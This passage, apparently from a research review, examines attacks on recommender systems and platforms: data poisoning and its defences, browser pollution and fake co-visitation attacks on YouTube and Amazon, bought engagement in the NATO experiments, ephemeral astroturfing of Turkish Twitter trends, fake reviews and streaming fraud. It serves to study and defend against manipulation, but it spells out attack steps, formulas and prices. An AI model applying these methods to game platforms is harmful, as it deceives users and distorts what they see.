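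Suppose, to simplify, that the disturbance acts directly on the scores and can move each by 0.05. A film that a viewer chose scores 0.60, and one the viewer ignored scores 0.55, so the opponent can swap the two scores. Training pushes the scores apart, and once the gap exceeds 0.10, no disturbance of that size can reverse their order.

Adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate, but Xiangnan He and colleagues reported that it improved recommendations by an average of 11.2% over ordinary training on three public datasets. A likely reason is that most users have rated very few items, so an ordinary model relies too heavily on chance patterns in the data, and the disturbances reduce this. But Zhang, Cao and colleagues argued in *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) that attacks often affect only some users, and that disturbances strong enough to protect those users make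 recommendations worse for everyone else. Their method therefore adjusts the strength for each user.

In the formula, an imaginary opponent slightly alters the model's numbers while the data stays the same. Fake users instead alter the data, and training on it can move the numbers much further than ε. If an obscure film has five real ratings and ten fake ones, the fake ratings will largely determine the numbers stored for it.

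The formula also assumes all the data is genuine. When a fake profile favours the target film over others, adversarial training makes that preference more stable, just as it does a real user's. The imaginary opponent tries to increase the total error, which someone promoting a single item doesn't need to do.

Adversarial Personalized Ranking never trains on fake users, so its training includes no examples of poisoning attacks. Adversarial training may still give some protection. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2021) offers a proof that it has a positive effect, but the paper's own method instead adds artificial users to the data. Their ratings reduce the recommender's error and so make hostile profiles less influential. In tests with five poisoning attacks on four datasets, this method protected the recommender better than the alternatives did, and in most cases it also improved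 accuracy on new data.

### Detectors trained on attacks

A platform can also train a detector on examples of attacks and remove the accounts it identifies. Li and colleagues' SemanticShield first uses a check that takes little compute to flag users who closely resemble another user or concentrate on unpopular items. A small language model then processes the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspect's history and assesses whether a real person would plausibly have chosen them. Older detectors use only the ID numbers of the items an account interacted with, so they can't detect that a combination of items makes no sense.

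The detector SemanticShield caught 98% to 100% of fake users from the six kinds of attack in its training data. It caught 97% to 100% from two kinds that were not in that data, and wrongly flagged at most 0.53% of real users. The older detectors were erratic; one found every fake user in some tests and none in others.

Even a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% matters when fake users are rare. Suppose a shop has 10,000 real customers and 100 fake ones. If SemanticShield performed as it did on clothing data, it would flag nearly all the fake customers and about 51 real ones, so a third of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. If only five customers were fake, a proportion that Mao and colleagues considered enough for an attack, about nine in ten flagged accounts would be real. A platform could give flagged accounts less weight, but it could hardly ban them all.

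The two attacks missing from SemanticShield's training data were also existing methods whose designers didn't know about SemanticShield. An adaptive attacker could design histories that a language model would rate as coherent, and could use a similar model to help write them. Nguyen and colleagues' agents adapt to feedback, but the five detectors they were tested against didn't include SemanticShield. Neither study therefore shows how well a current attack works against a current language-model detector.

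Certified training would avoid this uncertainty by guaranteeing a result against any attack up to a given size. PORE, a method from Jia and colleagues, trains many recommenders on different samples of the users and combines their recommendations by vote. A fake user affects only the samples that contain it, so a few fake users can change only a limited number of votes. PORE can therefore guarantee that at least r of the N items a user would have seen without an attack will remain in the list. The value of r falls as the number of fake users grows.

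This guarantee is meant for attacks that make recommendations worse in general. Even if nine of a user's ten recommended items are certain to remain, an attacker who wants to promote one item could still get it into the tenth place.

### From the laboratory to a platform

The simulations assume that attackers know a good deal. Qiao and colleagues gave their attacker a random quarter of the recorded interactions, and Mao and colleagues gave theirs data from half of the users. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) studies recommenders that also use details such as age and occupation, and assumes that the attacker can build a substitute recommender that handles those details similarly. Such assumptions are plausible for a shop with public reviews, but less so for a video service that keeps viewing histories private. Mao and colleagues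 acknowledge that their attack may transfer poorly if the attacker has only data from an unrelated platform.

Accounts are also free in the simulations. On a platform with 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 accounts, all of which must avoid removal until the system next trains. It is unknown whether the percentages from the book data would hold at that scale. If they did, these accounts would put an item in the top twenty of about 114,000 people, or little more than one person per account. An attacker who only wanted that many people to see a product could probably buy advertisements for less. Mao and colleagues say that their results aren't direct evidence about large commercial platforms, where an attacker would also have to pay for accounts and get past several kinds of fraud detection.

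Most simulations end when the target item enters a user's recommendation list. On a real platform, people would then see the item, and if they ignored it, the system would probably learn to show it less. Operators might also investigate a sudden rise in its ranking, and platforms retrain their detectors on the attacks they catch. Nguyen and colleagues' agents respond to signs of suppression, but the detectors and recommenders in their tests don't learn from the campaign.

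In other ways, the simulations may make recommenders look safer than they are. The attacker in these studies can only add new accounts, while real attackers can also buy old ones, organise real users or rewrite an item's description. Yang and colleagues argue that unrealistic attacks may lead researchers to overestimate robustness. Large platforms combine many components, but Qiao and colleagues point out that methods like the ones they attacked still help narrow down huge collections of items before the final ranking.

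Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues criticised machine-learning security research more broadly in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). They argued that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. They asked researchers to state precisely what an attacker can do and what each attack would cost. Qiao and colleagues' results lend some support to the point about simple tactics. On the smaller film dataset, random profiles achieved most of what the diffusion model did, so an engagement vendor would have little reason to pay for the model's additional effect.

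The agent-based attack weakens the criticism, because it doesn't compute gradients either. Its operator needs a language model and a supply of accounts, but no expertise in recommender systems. The main obstacle is then obtaining the accounts, a step the simulation leaves out.

Researchers who design attacks defend the work as a way to find weaknesses before criminals do. Yang and colleagues give this purpose, along with improving defences. The argument is strongest when a study reveals a mechanism that a platform can check for in its own system, such as indirect promotion, where a platform that watches only the promoted item might miss the go-between. It is weaker when a study reports only a higher exposure figure on the same film ratings, because an engineer learns little about what to fix. Publication also helps attackers as well as defenders, and Nguyen and colleagues have released their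 code.

A platform could settle much of this by running the published attacks against a private copy of its own recommender, with its real defences switched on. Outsiders have no such copy, but some have tried attacks on live services such as YouTube and Amazon.

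## Experiments on running platforms

Three experiments published in 2013 and 2017 tested whether false signals could change what a live platform showed or how its users behaved. The platforms have changed greatly since, so the results describe them as they were then. A NATO-accredited research centre has run a different kind of experiment six times since 2019, buying fake engagement and counting how much of it the platforms remove.

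### False histories

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed how to change people's recommendations without fake accounts. The attacker places hidden code on an ordinary web page. When somebody opens the page, the code makes their browser send requests to YouTube, Google or Amazon, and the service records these requests as the person's own views or searches. It then personalises its results for interests the person never had. The researchers called this a pollution attack.

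YouTube at that time listed 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video and chose at most two of them based on the viewer's history. The researchers picked 100 popular channels and, for each one, 25 videos to promote. They found other videos that led YouTube to recommend those 25, and added these other videos to the history of a new account. Promoted videos then took both personalised places beside all 114 test videos. The attack also worked for a video the researchers had just uploaded. Volunteers had watched it together with a second new video fewer than 70 times, which was enough for YouTube to associate the two.

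A new account has no genuine history to offset the false one, so the researchers also tried the attack on 22 volunteers who had used YouTube heavily. Fourteen of them (64%) saw a promoted video each of the three times they checked. Longer histories generally gave more protection, although one account with almost 3,500 earlier views still showed promoted videos in nearly 80% of tests.

The false signals on Google were search terms. Google personalized its results using both a person's last few searches and their whole search history, and the researchers attacked each kind of personalization separately.

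| What the attack changed | Pages already on the first page that moved up | Pages from later results that reached the first page |
|---|---|---|
| Recent searches | 371 of 846 (44%) | 358 of 1,290 (28%) |
| Whole search history | 851 of 4,959 (17%) | 80 of 11,020 (under 1%) |

The second row overstates the attack's effectiveness, because the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and counted a success if any set worked. Recent searches were easier to exploit, but the effect ended after ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first.

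Amazon's home page recommended products based on the customer's latest views and searches. False views and searches got about 78% of best-selling products onto the page, but only 5% of gift cards. The attack failed more often with obscure products, probably because Amazon had little data linking them to other products.

A pollution attack affects only people who open the attacker's page, so its reach depends on how many visitors the page gets. Because the attack writes to those visitors' histories, it also exposes a weakness in the separate cutoffs for each user that De Toni and colleagues proposed. Those cutoffs would stop hostile users from spoiling anyone else's feed only if nobody else could write to a user's history.

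Services could block this particular attack fairly easily. They could refuse requests that don't carry a code issued by their own pages, although they would then lose what they learn from people's activity on other sites. YouTube could also have ignored any signal that someone had watched a long video when the signal arrived only a few seconds after the video started. Xing and colleagues described their attacks as fragile.

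### False visits

In 2017, Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tried to change recommendations for everybody. Their target was the kind of list that Amazon headed "People who viewed this also viewed". To make such a list, a service counts how often people visit two items in the same session and calculates

similarity of A and B = visits to both ÷ f(visits to A, visits to B)

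The function f corrects for popularity, since people visit a very popular item alongside almost everything. According to a paper by YouTube's engineers, YouTube multiplied the two items' visit counts. The number of visits to A then affects every candidate for A's list equally, so the order depends on the share of each candidate's visits that came alongside A.

Suppose that 40% of the visits to a rival video came alongside video A. The attacker's video has 300 views, none of them alongside A. After m false visits that pair it with A, its share is m/(300 + m), which passes 40% once m exceeds 200. In general, an item with w earlier views overtakes a rival with share r when

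m > w × r / (1 − r)

An item with few views is easy to promote. YouTube excluded videos below a minimum popularity, which limits this weakness but doesn't remove it.

The researchers chose 40 items on each of five services, 20 to promote and 20 to push out of other items' lists. They spent about a week estimating the numbers the services kept hidden, then three weeks making false visits from a single computer. They checked the lists and adjusted the attack every twelve hours.

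YouTube was the easiest target. On average, each promoted video appeared in the top nine suggestions for more than 200 other videos, and the attack succeeded with more than half of the videos it targeted. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared in the top three suggestions for more than 20 other restaurants, and on LinkedIn a promoted person appeared in about 15 more lists than before. The attack worked less well on eBay, which hid its visit counts and gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors.

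On Amazon, the attack worked only for products that hardly anyone was buying. Once a product had sold about five times within a certain period, Amazon replaced the list based on views with one based on purchases. Yang and Gong did not try to manipulate purchases because they would have had to buy the products. This supports the expectation that rankings based on purchases cost more to manipulate than those based on clicks.

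The 200 YouTube videos had more than 600,000 past views between them, but the researchers did not measure how many people later saw a promoted video or clicked on it. They also report no comparison group of items they left alone. Lists change on their own over three weeks, so some of the items that dropped out might have done so anyway.

This study partly repeated the earlier one, attacking YouTube and Amazon again by another method. Its results are weak evidence about YouTube today, because Google researchers had already described a neural network that chose recommendations for YouTube users by the time the study appeared, and Yang and Gong did not know whether their attack would work against it. Some of their advice should still apply to lists based on visits. In their simulations, rounding the displayed view counts to the nearest 2,000 or so reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, because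 the attacker could no longer calculate how many false visits each target needed.

### One false vote

False signals can also influence people directly. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. The researchers gave comments a single random vote, which appeared to come from a user who had or had not enjoyed the comment, as Aral explained in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review).

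*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a paper in *Science*, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned votes to comments. A false up vote made further up votes 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Because the assignment was random, better comments can't explain the difference. The paper concludes that final ratings depend partly on early votes. An early fake like can therefore attract real ones, which remain even if the platform deletes the fake.

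False down votes attracted some more down votes, but other users responded with even more up votes. Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence than of positive influence, and more likely to correct it. Users cannot counter a mute or a report they cannot see, so hidden negative signals may do more harm than visible ones.

At least one follow-up experiment, by Cicognani and colleagues, reinforced the original result, according to iiab.live's encyclopedia article *Social influence bias*. Neither experiment involved a modern video feed, where people may pay less attention to the number of likes.

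The result matters for platforms that exclude fake engagement from their ranking formula but still display it. On such a platform, 5,000 fake likes would not directly raise a post's rank, but viewers would see them and some might add genuine likes, which the formula would count.

### Buying engagement to see what survives

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, in Riga, runs what its researchers call red-team experiments to test whether platforms remove purchased engagement. The researchers open accounts under false identities, publish harmless posts, and buy engagement for those posts from vendors. They record which accounts deliver the engagement and return weeks later to see what is left.

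*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) covers the latest round, which took place between September and November 2025. The researchers used 28 accounts to publish 126 posts on seven platforms and bought engagement from ten vendors. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 accounts. Five weeks after the purchase, they checked how many of those accounts still existed. In earlier rounds, this check took place after four weeks.

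| Accounts removed | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71% | 50% | 2% | 96% |
| X | 55% | 26% | 50% | 82% |
| YouTube | 0% | 0% | 2% | 55% |
| Bluesky | not tested | not tested | not tested | 55% |
| Facebook | 4% | 1% | 25% | 39% |
| Instagram | 7% | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| TikTok | 2% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Average without VKontakte and Bluesky | 14% | 9% | 18% | 40% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues emphasise that the platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, the highest rate in the series. This average weights all seven platforms equally, however many accounts each hosted. VKontakte, a Russian network whose removal rate jumped from 2% to 96% in a year, raised the average a lot, and Bluesky, which was new to the test, raised it a little. Without these two, the average is 40.4%.

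The comparison with earlier years also needs correcting. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give averages of 20% for 2021, 14% for 2022 and 13% for 2024. The previous report, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024), also called *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, gave 25%, 16% and 15% for the same years. Adding the rates of the six platforms tested in those years and dividing by seven produces the lower figures, so Bluesky may have been counted as a zero before it joined the test. The lower figures make the recent improvement look slightly larger than it was.

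Even so, the average removal rate for the five platforms in the last row of the table more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and YouTube went from removing almost nothing to removing more than half. X's result is also better than the report's summary suggests. The summary gives X's 2024 rate, about half of the fake accounts, while the main text gives 82%.

Better defences may not have caused all of the improvement. The extra week gave platforms more time. The researchers also used ten vendors instead of six, and some of the new ones may have sold accounts that were easier to spot. The researchers bought about four times as much engagement as in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk had suggested that the 2024 experiment mostly escaped detection because it was so small. If they were right, the larger purchase should have been easier to detect even if the platforms had changed nothing.

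VKontakte's rates of 71%, 50%, 2% and 96% are hard to explain by gradual changes in its defences. A vendor probably runs many accounts in the same way, so a platform that identifies one of them may identify nearly all of them. A platform's results for one year may therefore depend on a handful of vendors, even though the results cover thousands of accounts.

### Accounts go, likes stay

The researchers also counted how much of the engagement was still online after four weeks. These are the figures, rounded to whole numbers.

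| Engagement still online | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 74% | 83% | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 97% | 92% | 90% | 79% | 56% |
| VKontakte | not tested | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Facebook | 97% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 92% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 100% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100% |

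Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two figures for TikTok in 2025, 68.13% in their table and 83.13% in the text, and one is presumably a typing error. The text groups TikTok with Instagram as one of the weaker platforms, which fits 83.13% better, since 68.13% would put it ahead of Facebook and VKontakte. TikTok did better than in 2024 on either figure.

VKontakte and Bluesky removed accounts much more thoroughly than engagement. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. Customers therefore kept most or all of the engagement they had bought, even after the vendor lost the accounts. TikTok, by contrast, removed at least 17% of the engagement but only 4% of the accounts.

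When a platform deletes an account, the vendor has to replace it before the next sale, which raises the cost of future attacks. Deleting a like instead hurts the customer who bought it, but only if the post is still spreading.

### Prices and delivery

Fake engagement remains cheap, although the cost of the 2025 experiment is not entirely clear. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues state that €252 bought the engagement on the 126 posts, but they also give €252 as the cost of a separate experiment with advertisements, for which they list payments of €130 and €121. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten cryptocurrency payments to the vendors, totalling about $230, so the engagement probably cost a few hundred euros at most. If €252 is right, each like, view, comment or share cost about a quarter of a cent.

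The cost per action was almost the same in 2024 as in 2025, when €58 bought 24,258 actions in 2024. In 2022 it was about 0.6 cents, according to figures in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023). Comments, which cost several times as much as likes, made up 18% of the 2025 purchase but only 5% of the earlier ones, so the price of an identical purchase may well have fallen since 2024.

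Accounts cost more than single actions. In 2025, the average price of an account was 0.8 cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X, 6.7 on YouTube, 7.2 on TikTok, 8.6 on Facebook, 11.6 on Bluesky and 71.5 on VKontakte. Researchers often treat a high price as a sign of a strong defence, because vendors have to recover the cost of the accounts they lose. X doesn't fit this pattern well, because it removed 82% of the accounts, yet they were among the cheapest. Its defences are reflected instead in the price of engagement, as a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers cost more on X than on any other platform.

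The break-even condition given earlier depends on the price an attacker pays per surviving account. If the accounts on sale were removed at the same rate as those in the experiment, an account that lasted five weeks would cost about 7 cents on X and 1 cent on Instagram. These are still very small sums for anyone who expects to earn money from the extra reach.

The vendors seem to be doing steady business. Latvia's investigators could trace only four of the ten payments to the vendors' own cryptocurrency addresses. One address, belonging to a vendor apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 26 months, and another vendor's had received about $124,000 in 28 months. Both vendors may have other addresses, so these are minimum figures.

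Vendors delivered about 96% of orders within 72 hours in 2024, but only 76.5% in 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the slowdown as a sign that platforms are blocking or deleting fake engagement as it arrives. Vendors might also slow down on purpose, because a post that gains likes gradually looks more natural. Either way, customers get less fake engagement in the first hours, when it has the most effect.

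Some vendors deliver more than the customer ordered to make up for losses, which can make removal rates misleading. If a customer orders 100 likes, the vendor sends 130, and the platform removes a quarter of them, about 97 remain. Fredheim and colleagues found that vendors increasingly did this between 2020 and 2022.

### Advertisements

In a separate experiment, the researchers bought fake accounts that were ready to run advertisements and used them to promote posts on five platforms. The advertisements cost €130 and received 206,234 views. The laboratory attack on book recommendations would need 100,000 fake accounts to reach about 114,000 people on a very large platform, if it worked there at all. Those accounts alone would cost about €800 at Instagram's price, the lowest of the seven prices, while 114,000 advertisement views would cost about €72. An attacker might still prefer recommendations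 because they carry no advertising label and users may trust them more.

The researchers also bought fake comments for the advertisements. After three days, Instagram showed more than three times the number ordered, X about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. TikTok and Facebook had both left most of the fake engagement on ordinary posts in place. They may protect advertisements more carefully, or the vendors may have had trouble delivering comments to advertisements on those platforms. If TikTok does block such comments, it could perhaps use that defence more widely.

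### Telling the platforms

At the end of each round, the researchers report a sample of the fake accounts through the ordinary complaint process and check five days later whether those accounts are still up. Until 2025, no platform had removed more than 12% of the reported accounts. In 2025, Facebook removed nearly a quarter, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%.

X and VKontakte did worst on this measure, although they had removed the most accounts on their own. This may be because the researchers report accounts after five weeks, when only those the platform has missed remain. On X, these were the 18% that had escaped a fairly effective detector, while on Facebook they included many that were probably easier to recognise.

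A slow response to complaints also has advantages. Platforms told Fredheim and colleagues that they tend to wait until complaints about an account reach a threshold. A platform that deleted accounts after one complaint would let any organised group silence its opponents, as in the dispute over Twitter's reputation score. Many of the reported accounts do eventually disappear, but the share varies by platform. When Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk returned in 2024 to accounts that the researchers had reported in 2022, only 11% of those on X were still active, compared with between 82% and 95% on YouTube and TikTok.

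In 2025, the researchers also approached the platforms, and only TikTok agreed to discuss the results. The researchers gave TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, and the fake engagement on those posts disappeared. Similar engagement on manipulated posts outside the sample stayed online.

TikTok could evidently deal with fake engagement once someone pointed it out. Finding it among billions of ordinary likes is harder, and the risk of false alarms may lead a platform to act only when it is very sure the engagement is fake. A list from researchers who bought the engagement themselves removes that doubt. TikTok's staff may also have investigated the sample by hand, which they could hardly do for every post.

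This result is disappointing for anyone who uses red-teaming to improve a system. The examples shown to TikTok were meant to help it find the rest. The remaining posts came from the same experiment and had engagement from the same vendors, so a search for similar patterns might have found them. TikTok fixed the examples but, as far as the researchers could see, left the underlying weakness in place.

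According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, TikTok replied that its defences combined rules, specialist teams, machine learning and monitoring of the market for fake accounts. It also said that its removal of fake engagement had improved since the previous round, and that its own records confirmed this. The experiment supports the claim about engagement, but the share of fake accounts TikTok removed rose only from 3% to 4%. TikTok attributed trends in manipulation to the wider market and to changes in attackers' methods, and said its priority was to keep its defences working in real time.

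### Removal and reach

The main limitation of the series is that it measures the removal of fake likes rather than their effect on ranking or reach. The researchers counted the likes that remained on a post, but not the real people who saw the post because of them. A platform that ignored all fake likes when ranking posts but deleted none would do very badly in this test, while one that deleted them all just before the four-week check would get a perfect score.

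Fredheim and colleagues were aware of this problem. They wrote that platforms had found it convenient to focus less on keeping commercial manipulators out and more on limiting the reach of their posts. They added that they would need more data to judge whether that approach works. The platforms have this data, since they know which accounts they distrust and how many other people saw each post.

Another objection is that the experiment uses harmless posts from accounts that hardly anyone follows. Platforms have repeatedly told the researchers that they prioritise content that could have a large effect or cause harm, so a platform could reasonably leave these posts alone and still respond firmly to a campaign before an election. Fredheim and colleagues replied that cheap commercial accounts behave in very recognisable ways, and that a system which misses them is unlikely to catch a more determined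 attacker. This is persuasive about detection, but it doesn't show whether a platform would act on what it detected.

The accounts also come from the cheap end of the market. The analytics company Cyabra, which contributed to the 2025 report, compared older fake accounts with newer ones. The older accounts mainly interacted with one another, while the newer ones used AI to write comments that fitted into real conversations under popular posts. An operator using the newer kind may need only a few well-placed comments. Removal rates for thousands of bulk likes are weak evidence of how often platforms catch such accounts.

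A randomised experiment could measure reach directly. Researchers would publish pairs of similar posts, choose one from each pair at random, buy engagement for it, and compare how many real people saw each post. They would need help from the platform, because outsiders usually can't separate real views from fake ones. If the bought engagement worked, the experiment would also push manipulated posts into the feeds of people who had not agreed to take part. The NATO researchers avoided this ethical problem by keeping their posts harmless and their impact low.

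## Fake trends, reviews and streams measured from outside

The NATO researchers knew which likes were fake because they had bought them. Researchers who study manipulation that others paid for have to recognise it first, which depends on the attackers leaving a pattern.

### Fake trends in Turkey

Twitter's trends list shows words and hashtags that many people have suddenly started using. Agencies in Turkey sold places on this list. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, a study they extended until 2021, worked out how the agencies did it:

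1. Hundreds of accounts controlled by one operator each post the client's phrase once, within a few minutes of one another. Each adds random words from a Turkish dictionary, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".
2. The accounts delete these posts, usually within ten minutes.
3. Twitter, which updates the list every five minutes, counts the deleted posts anyway, and the phrase appears as a trend.
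4. The client posts something containing the phrase, and people who click on the trend see the client's post first.

Astroturfing means faking grassroots support, and the researchers called this kind "ephemeral" because the evidence disappears. In 71% of cases, the operators had deleted every post before the phrase reached the trends list. Hijacked accounts made up much of the network, and the deletions hid the nonsense posts from the accounts' owners as well as the public. Of the 13 owners the researchers contacted, some didn't know about the hijacking, and others knew but felt helpless or didn't think it mattered much.

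The researchers uncovered the attack using a public sample of 1% of all tweets, which included deletion notices, and an account they deliberately signed up for a free-follower scheme advertised by fake trends. Over the next six months, the account posted and deleted 563 tweets without their involvement. They classified a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted random-word tweets for it (about 400 across Twitter) and if more than 45% of the trend's random-word tweets had been deleted. On 851 hand-labelled trends set aside for testing, this rule flagged no genuine trends as fake and missed about 1% of the fakes.

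Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule found 19,485 different fake trends and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them. The fakes made up only 6.6% of the top fifty trends, but the operators aimed for the top of the list, where people look. In the summer of 2019, fakes filled 47% of the top five places in Turkey on an average day, and about a fifth of the top ten worldwide. The Turkish figure peaked at 68% on 19 June, four days before the rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election.

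About 95% of the attacks that used hashtags succeeded, although the sample may have missed small attacks that failed. A typical fake trend reached the trending list about five minutes after its tweets appeared, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. It then stayed for 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered the top ten. In at least nine cases out of ten, there had been little or no real discussion of the phrase beforehand.

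The researchers could not count how many people saw a fake trend or cared about it. One fake trend advertising a café drew posts only from the bots. But a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" caused a public controversy, and several academic studies later treated it as spontaneous public opinion.

Most of the demand for fake trends was commercial or came from people with a grievance. Of 6,566 fake trends in 2019, about a third were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites. Almost a fifth were appeals to the government, for example to hire more food engineers, and 12% concerned party politics. One group of bots promoted the ruling party and its main rival 80 times each, so its operators were evidently selling a service rather than supporting either party.

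### Removing accounts without fixing the list

Elmas and colleagues reported the attack to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter first acknowledged that the attacks existed, then promised to forward the details to the relevant team. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) reports a total of about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 bots by the end of 2022. Both counts are probably underestimates, because a 1% sample misses some attacks. The table shows how the share of fakes changed.

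| Period | Average share of Turkey's top five trends that were fake |
|---|---|
| June to September 2019 | 47% |
| 2020 | 21% |
| January to November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |

Twitter carried out six or seven mass purges of the bots from June 2018 onwards (Elmas gives both numbers), each of which stopped at least 2,000 accounts in a month. The largest, in October and November 2021, stopped more than 10,000. The share of fake trends fell to 10% by March 2022 but had doubled by that November.

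The operators recovered quickly because they, or their suppliers, seem to have kept accounts in reserve. Of the bots still on the platform in 2023, 65% first took part in an attack more than a year after they were created. A platform that filters new accounts may also treat accounts that have sat unused for a year as more trustworthy.

Twitter doesn't seem to have chosen which bots to remove by looking for accounts that repeatedly posted and deleted trending phrases. That search should have caught the most active bots first, but about 40% of the bots had disappeared by February 2023, whether Elmas had seen them attack once or more than twenty times.

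Another part of Twitter's software may have recognised some of the fakes. Twitter displayed a tweet count beside many trends, and the median count was 18,000 for fake trends and 27,000 for others, even though the sample contained more surviving tweets about the fakes. Elmas and colleagues suggest that Twitter may have excluded bot-like accounts from this count. If so, it discarded suspicious tweets when showing users how popular a trend was, but not when deciding whether to list the trend.

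Ignoring deleted tweets when calculating trends would probably have hurt the operators more than another purge. They would have had to leave their nonsense tweets online, where users could report them and the owners of hijacked accounts would notice them. Genuine trends would have lost little, since most of them had no deleted tweets in the sample. The operators could have switched to more convincing tweets, but those take more work to produce, and hijacked accounts would still have been much harder to use.

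In February 2023, 200 bots posted a phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" within the same minute. The phrase became the top trend in Turkey and the eighth worldwide. Two hundred accounts would cost less than €3 at the average price the NATO researchers recorded for X accounts in 2025, though cheap accounts might not work as well as the operators' older ones. Elmas was still observing attacks on 7 April 2023, when the fake share varied between 9% and 35%. X has since rewritten the code that ranks its feeds, but that does not show whether its trends list still counts deleted posts.

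### Fake reviews on Amazon

Sellers who want fake reviews on Amazon can recruit real customers. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected data from private Facebook groups where sellers did this. A member buys the product, gives it a good review, and gets the money back from the seller. The researchers identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting and tracked their ratings, reviews and sales rank on Amazon.

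Ratings and review numbers rose while sellers were recruiting reviewers, but the increase didn't last. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but typically more than three months after they appeared, when the seller had already benefited. Sellers might also have advertised more or cut prices while recruiting, so a better sales rank alone would not prove that the reviews had increased sales. The researchers therefore studied a short period in which Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual, and concluded that the manipulation had a large effect on sales.

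When sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. The rise in one-star reviews suggests that many customers had bought something worse than they expected. This is evidence against the view of some economists that fake reviews might work like advertising and help good products get noticed.

A fake review of this kind costs the seller a product, whereas the NATO researchers paid a fraction of a cent per like. The higher cost evidently didn't deter these sellers, because a better rank brought them paying customers.

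### AI-generated songs and automated listeners

Music streaming services pay royalties based on play counts, so a fake play can earn money even if it doesn't affect recommendations. AI song generators have also made tracks cheap to produce.

The French streaming service Deezer publishes estimates from its own detection systems. According to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), up to 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. On peak days in June 2026, AI-generated tracks made up more than half of new uploads, but account for 1% to 3% of plays.

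Together, these company figures imply that most fraudulent plays were of music not generated by AI. If AI-generated tracks had 3% of all plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, they contributed 2.55 percentage points of the 8% of plays that were fraudulent, or about a third. If they had 1%, they contributed about a tenth. This assumes that the 1% to 3% range also applied in 2025.

Deezer recognises AI-generated tracks by faint traces that the generators leave in the audio. It claims that its detector misses about two such tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. These figures don't measure how well Deezer identifies fake listeners, who can also play music made by people.

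Deezer doesn't pay royalties for plays it considers fraudulent. It also keeps all detected AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, whether or not anyone has faked their plays. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) announced for the company that this affected more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. In July 2026, Deezer said it would also delete AI-generated tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

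Excluding AI-generated tracks protects Deezer's recommendations even when the company fails to notice fake plays, because no number of plays can get an excluded track recommended. It also penalises people who release AI-generated music honestly. Deezer credits the exclusion for the small share of plays that these tracks receive, but listeners might have ignored most of them anyway. Such tracks do reach people on other services. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one in their playlists, though a large collection could easily include one.

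Spotify's latest figures count tracks rather than fraudulent plays. In October 2026, the company announced that it had kept more than 50 million spam or low-quality AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations that year and had deleted more than 75 million spam tracks altogether, according to Daily Sabah's *Spotify blocks over 50M AI-generated, spam tracks from recommendations*. Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026) pointed out that Spotify had already given the 75 million figure in September 2025 and would not provide a newer one. The figure therefore can't show whether deletions have sped up or slowed down.

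Spotify bases its decisions partly on which tracks listeners skip, ignore or report. Qazinform's *Spotify removes 50 million AI spam tracks* reports that it also looks for mass uploads, duplicate tracks and unnaturally short songs. A fraudster can make bots play a song to the end but can't stop real listeners from skipping it. Skips are therefore a useful signal once a track reaches real people, but less so for a track that only bots have played. Spotify says complaints about spam tracks in recommendations have fallen markedly. Neither company has said how often fake plays had previously led its system to recommend a track to real listeners.

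### TikTok's payments for protest videos

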